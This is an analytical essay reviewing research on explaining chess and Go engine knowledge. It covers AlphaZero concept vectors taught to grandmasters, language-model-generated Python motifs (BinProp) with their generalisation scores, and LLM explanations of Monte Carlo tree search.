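The player with the lowest initial score gained the most and the player with the highest gained the least, as we would expect if the initial scores were partly luck. This effect can't explain why the average rose, but it makes the first grandmaster's jump less impressive. Schut and colleagues also mention overthinking and differences in puzzle difficulty as possible influences.

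Using AlphaZero's move as the correct answer is reasonable because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person. But a player can choose the right move for the wrong reason, or choose another move that is nearly as good and get no credit. Scoring each answer by how much value it loses according to the search would give partial credit and extract more information from each puzzle.

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

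The clearest success is a concept on which one grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. Schut and colleagues show two of the puzzles the grandmaster missed in the first phase.

In the first, it is White's ninth move. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which puts a bishop on e3, a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, moving the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal. The idea becomes clear only several moves later:

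1. Black pushes a pawn from h7 to h6 to chase the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to e3. It now stands where the grandmaster wanted it, and it is again Black's turn. The only difference is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.
2. Black castles, which tucks the king away behind its pawns, including the one on h6.
3. White's knight captures a knight on d4, a black pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes that pawn.
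4. Black's other knight jumps to g4. This opens a line from Black's bishop to the white queen. White leaves the queen where it is and captures the knight with a pawn.
5. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop.

White has given up a queen, which players usually count as 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, which count as 3 each. A sacrifice like this normally needs an immediate reward, such as checkmate. Here White keeps bringing out pieces, because Black's king is exposed and will stay exposed. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better with the pawn on h6 and would be lost without it there.

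Black doesn't have to enter this line, so the move needs other advantages. The Lichess post gives one. If White plays the bishop to e3 at once, Black can exchange knights, reposition the other knight and advance a pawn to f5 with a good game, but that advance is weaker with the pawn already on h6.

The solution to the second puzzle is the quiet move 21.Qd2. In one line, White advances a pawn to b4 five moves later, even though White's king is on b1. Black's queen takes the pawn with check. This leaves White's king more exposed, but White gains space and ends up better. The grandmaster called 21.Qd2 useful but described the plan with b4 as "not natural".

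The Lichess blogger doubts that such examples involve new concepts at all. Strong players know the idea of provoking a weakness and may well consider 9.Bg5. But the move works only if a queen sacrifice four moves later succeeds, and that depends on the position of one pawn. A player who misses the sacrifice will reject 9.Bg5 even if they understand the idea, so the mistake would be a failure of calculation.

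This is a serious objection to the claim that AlphaZero has concepts that people lack, and the 9.Bg5 puzzle fits it well. It does less damage to the claim that the players learned something, because their ability to calculate presumably didn't improve during the study. They may have learned which unlikely moves deserve a longer look. Schut and colleagues similarly suggest that people and AlphaZero differ mainly in which ideas they consider relevant in a given position.

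### Space instead of material

The preprint also presents a concept that was not taught successfully. Schut and colleagues describe it as preferring space to material, and the White pawn advances 33.g4 and 18.a4 solve two of its puzzles.

In chess, space means the area a player controls, usually behind a line of advanced pawns. The side with more space can move its pieces freely, while the other side's pieces get in each other's way. Every grandmaster knows that gaining space can be worth giving up a pawn, but it is hard to judge when. The lost pawn is easy to count, while the extra space may take 20 moves to produce an advantage, and the opponent may free their cramped pieces before then.

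A handful of examples may be a poor way to teach such a judgement. The prototypes show only positions where AlphaZero makes the trade, not similar ones where it refuses, so they give the player little help in learning when to refuse it. The method for finding the concept compared a preferred line with a less preferred one, and showing players both would pass on more of that information. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, in which players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies.

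This concept may not be harder than the successful one, however. The pawn sacrifice on b4 in the second puzzle above also gives up material for space. With four puzzles before and four after, the difference between the two concepts could easily be luck.

### Moves for a perfect opponent

Some of the players' disagreements with AlphaZero were about the purpose of a move. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues report the view that some of AlphaZero's choices are right only against an opponent who plays perfectly. Against a human, a different move may be better because it poses problems they are likely to get wrong.

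For example, suppose AlphaZero's move is worth 0.30 on its scale from −1 to +1, whatever the opponent does. A second move is worth 0.25 against the best reply, but 0.70 if the opponent makes a mistake. If opponents make that mistake one time in five, the second move is worth 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.34 on average. A grandmaster would be right to choose it, but the study would score it as incorrect.

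AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so it had no reason to learn which positions people find difficult. Schut and colleagues list this as one of two likely sources of the difference between AlphaZero and human players, along with people's prior beliefs about which concepts apply. Some of the grandmasters' "errors" in both phases may therefore not be gaps in knowledge. The grandmasters may also have improved because they realised that the puzzles assumed a perfect opponent and adjusted their answers.

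### Why the concepts have no names

Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters by example because their method produces a vector with no description in words. They also avoided written explanations because these could be wrong and would make new ideas sound familiar. Chess coaches already teach with sets of puzzles on a common theme, so the grandmasters knew the format.

They do offer tentative summaries, but concede that it may not be clear what the two example puzzles for the concept behind 9.Bg5 have in common. They summarize that concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims. This description fits a large share of good chess moves and can't be used to decide whether a new position contains the concept. The concept graph relates a vector to known terms, but it also doesn't show when the concept applies.

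### Testing a description on new positions

Writing a description as a program makes it testable. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) ask a language model to explain a move with short Python functions, which they call motifs. Each motif takes a position and returns True or False. A motif is a good explanation if it returns True after the better move and False after a weaker one, in positions the language model has not seen.

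They took 100 positions from master games in which the chess engine Stockfish 18 finds one move that keeps an advantage of about a pawn and another that loses it. For each position they used Stockfish to generate three groups of later positions:

- **Positives** follow the better move and keep the advantage.
- **Negatives** follow the weaker move.
- **Nearby negatives** begin with the better move, but the player with the advantage goes wrong later and loses it.

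Press and Golubev show the language model four positive and four negative positions, then test its motifs on eight unseen positions from each group. A motif's generalisation score is its lowest accuracy across the groups.

Suppose a motif is "Black has a pawn on d6". In one of their examples, this is true of the positives and false of the negatives, because the two moves lead to different pawn structures. But it is also true of the nearby negatives, where the advantage has gone. Its accuracy on them is therefore zero, which makes its score zero.

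This failure is like that of a concept direction that depends on one channel at h4, and the nearby negatives would be a good test for directions too. Schut and colleagues already use similar negatives to fit their directions, since many of their dispreferred lines leave the preferred line after several moves. Press and Golubev reserve such negatives for testing. They also let only the player with the advantage make mistakes and compare only positions with the same player to move, which avoids two of the point-of-view problems in the contrast constraints.

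### Building a stock of motifs

When Press and Golubev simply asked language models for general chess concepts, most answers described accidental features of the board. One motif from Anthropic's model Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. This was true of all the examples the model had seen, but also of every nearby negative.

Their alternative, BinProp, first builds a collection of motifs that are useful across many games. They collected 100,000 positions that are good for the player to move and 100,000 that are bad, according to an engine. For 100 steps, a language model proposes a motif, a program measures how often it is true in each set, and the model gets the result as feedback. A motif's separation, Δ, is the difference between the two rates. Being ahead in material is true of 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage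 points. A motif stays in the collection if its Δ exceeds 1 percentage point and it doesn't overlap too much with a stronger one.

To explain a move, BinProp measures each stored motif's accuracy on the positives and on the negatives for that move, and takes the lower of the two as the motif's fit. It multiplies this fit by Δ and selects the motifs with the highest products. Another call to the language model turns these motifs into ordinary sentences.

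The table gives average generalisation scores, in per cent, for the four models with the highest BinProp scores in Go. The first two are from OpenAI and the last two from Anthropic.

| Model | Chess, direct answer | Chess, BinProp | Go, direct answer | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5 | 25.4 | 18.1 | 30.3 |
| Opus 5 | 4.9 | 29.1 | 19.0 | 30.1 |
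| Fable 5 | 3.1 | 29.6 | 15.9 | 31.4 |

BinProp did better than direct answers in both chess and Go for all eight models that Press and Golubev tested. In chess, the models averaged 23.5% with BinProp and 7.9% with direct answers. In Go, where players surround territory with stones, BinProp's motifs include estimates of territory from nearby stones and counts of groups that are close to capture, while direct answers often referred to fixed points on the board. The procedure also produced motifs for shogi and draughts.

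The improvement is clear, but the scores are low. Guessing at random for each position would average about 35%, higher than any score in the table, because the score is the worst of three accuracies that would each be about 50%. The comparison is a little unfair to BinProp, since positions from the same starting point are similar and a real rule tends to give the same answer to many of them. A meaningless rule that gave one random answer to each whole group would average only 12.5%. A fairer control would apply the motifs chosen for one position to the test positions of another. Without it, we can't tell how much of a score near 30% reflects a real explanation of the move.

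Press and Golubev found some independent support by using sets of ten motifs as the inputs to a simple linear evaluation of positions. Evaluations built from sets with higher generalisation scores matched Stockfish's choice between two continuations more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

They also asked 15 titled players, mostly well below grandmaster level, to choose between two explanations of why one position was better than another. The players preferred BinProp's explanation to the direct answer in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% interval of 48.5% to 70.9%, which includes an even split. On questions where everyone agreed, the figure was 74.6%, but the interval was even wider. The players did not have to use the explanations, so unlike the grandmaster study, this one doesn't test learning.

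### What the motifs leave out

BinProp looks for ideas that usually accompany a good position. Δ explicitly rewards motifs for tracking the expected result, whereas the worry with concept directions was that a vector might track only that. A complete engine evaluation written in Python would get an excellent generalisation score but explain nothing to a person.

Fable 5 has the highest score in chess, but 19 of its 20 motifs combine several ideas, so they can be true for different reasons in different positions. One of them covers profitable captures, pressure on weak pawns, advanced passed pawns and attacks on the king. Schut and colleagues wanted to avoid vectors that respond to several unrelated ideas, and a program can have the same fault. Opus 5 scores almost as well with simpler motifs, and 20 of its 30 are about a single idea.

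Rare ideas are unlikely to rank highly, because a motif must be true of more than 1,000 of the 100,000 good positions for Δ to exceed 1 point. The ranking also favours common ideas over precise ones. A motif for being ahead in material gets a product of 0.28 even if its fit is only 50%, whereas a motif with a Δ of 5 points gets 0.05 even if it fits perfectly. The queen sacrifice after 9.Bg5 would be almost impossible to capture this way, since a player who gives up a queen for two minor pieces is usually losing.

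The yes-or-no format is another limit. Space, king safety and activity all come in degrees, and a motif has to choose a threshold.

A list of concepts may also give a player too little to act on. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) turned an engine's strategy into text and evaluated whether people and language models could use it. They found natural language promising for both, but stressed that descriptions made only of concepts are limited and that it is important to test a strategy outside the engine's main line. In the 9.Bg5 puzzle, for example, "provoke a weakness near the king" doesn't tell White to leave the queen to be captured, and the main line doesn't help if Black answers the bishop move differently. Cui and colleagues also warn against using language models instead of people to judge such texts.

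### Asking questions of a search tree

A language model can also explain a search by reading its statistics. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) record the full tree, with its visit counts and average values, and let a user ask questions such as why the agent didn't choose another action. The language model, Llama 3.3, works out which part of the tree the question concerns. If the search barely explored that part, the system runs more simulations from there before it answers. Unlike earlier systems, it doesn't need experts to write logical templates for each new task.

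Lu and colleagues ran a small test using 21 questions they wrote about FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. The language model identified the type of question in 18 cases and the action in 15. Hand-written rules, with some human involvement, correctly determined in all 21 cases whether the tree already held enough evidence. The final explanation contained all the required evidence in 15 cases. Lu and colleagues call the results preliminary and have not yet tested the system with users.

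Checking that an explanation mentions the right evidence doesn't show that it is correct. In the published example, the agent moves left because that action has the highest average value, −0.733 compared with −0.761 and −0.789. The explanation then gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. The lower figure would make moving down much safer than moving left (58.4%). A reader without the search tree could not tell which figure is right.

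Even a perfect explanation of this kind would contain only values and visit counts. The search chose a move because its value was highest, but a chess player wants to know why the value is high. Values and visit counts can identify the position where two lines diverge, but someone still has to explain what changed on the board.

### Working without activations

BinProp needs only an engine that can evaluate positions and suggest continuations, so it works with Stockfish, Go programs and closed-source engines. Anyone can run a finished motif on any board and see where it fails. A motif also avoids the problems of scale, coordinates and missing constraints that make a fitted vector hard to interpret. AlphaZero's vectors are of little use outside DeepMind, although Schut and colleagues have published all the puzzles from the grandmaster study.

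The drawback of a motif is that it doesn't show how the engine reached its decision. Press and Golubev state that their score doesn't measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. Stockfish might prefer a move for reasons unrelated to the motif, even if the motif predicts its preferences well. Researchers can change a direction in a network's activations and see whether the network's choice changes, but they can't run this test on a motif, which is a Python function.

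A language model also proposes motifs based on the chess writing in its training data, and most are familiar, such as extra material or the advantage of two bishops. The odd exceptions include one that counts material only on a block of central squares and another that compares how many of each side's legal moves risk losing the piece that moves. But this method will not produce ideas that can't easily be put into words or code, which are the kind Schut and colleagues set out to find.

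Concept-Guided Chess Commentary, an earlier method, runs 21 linear probes on Leela's network and gives the most relevant concepts to a language model that writes the explanation. In Press and Golubev's test, it scored 5.1%, compared with 3.1% for direct answers and 29.6% for BinProp, all with Fable 5. This seems to favour working without activations, but the commentary had to be translated into Python before scoring and got zero if no translation passed their checks. BinProp's motifs are Python from the start and were selected on 200,000 positions. The 21 probes also cover only concepts that people had already named, so the result is weak evidence about directions fitted to the search's preferences.

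The two approaches could complement each other. BinProp's runs with the eight models produced 192 chess motifs, and a researcher could run all of them on the preferred and dispreferred lines of a concept's prototypes. A motif that is regularly true on the preferred lines and false on the others is a candidate name for the concept, which the researcher could then test on new positions. If no motif separates the lines but the concept does, that concept would be a better candidate for unnamed knowledge than one chosen by its novelty score alone.
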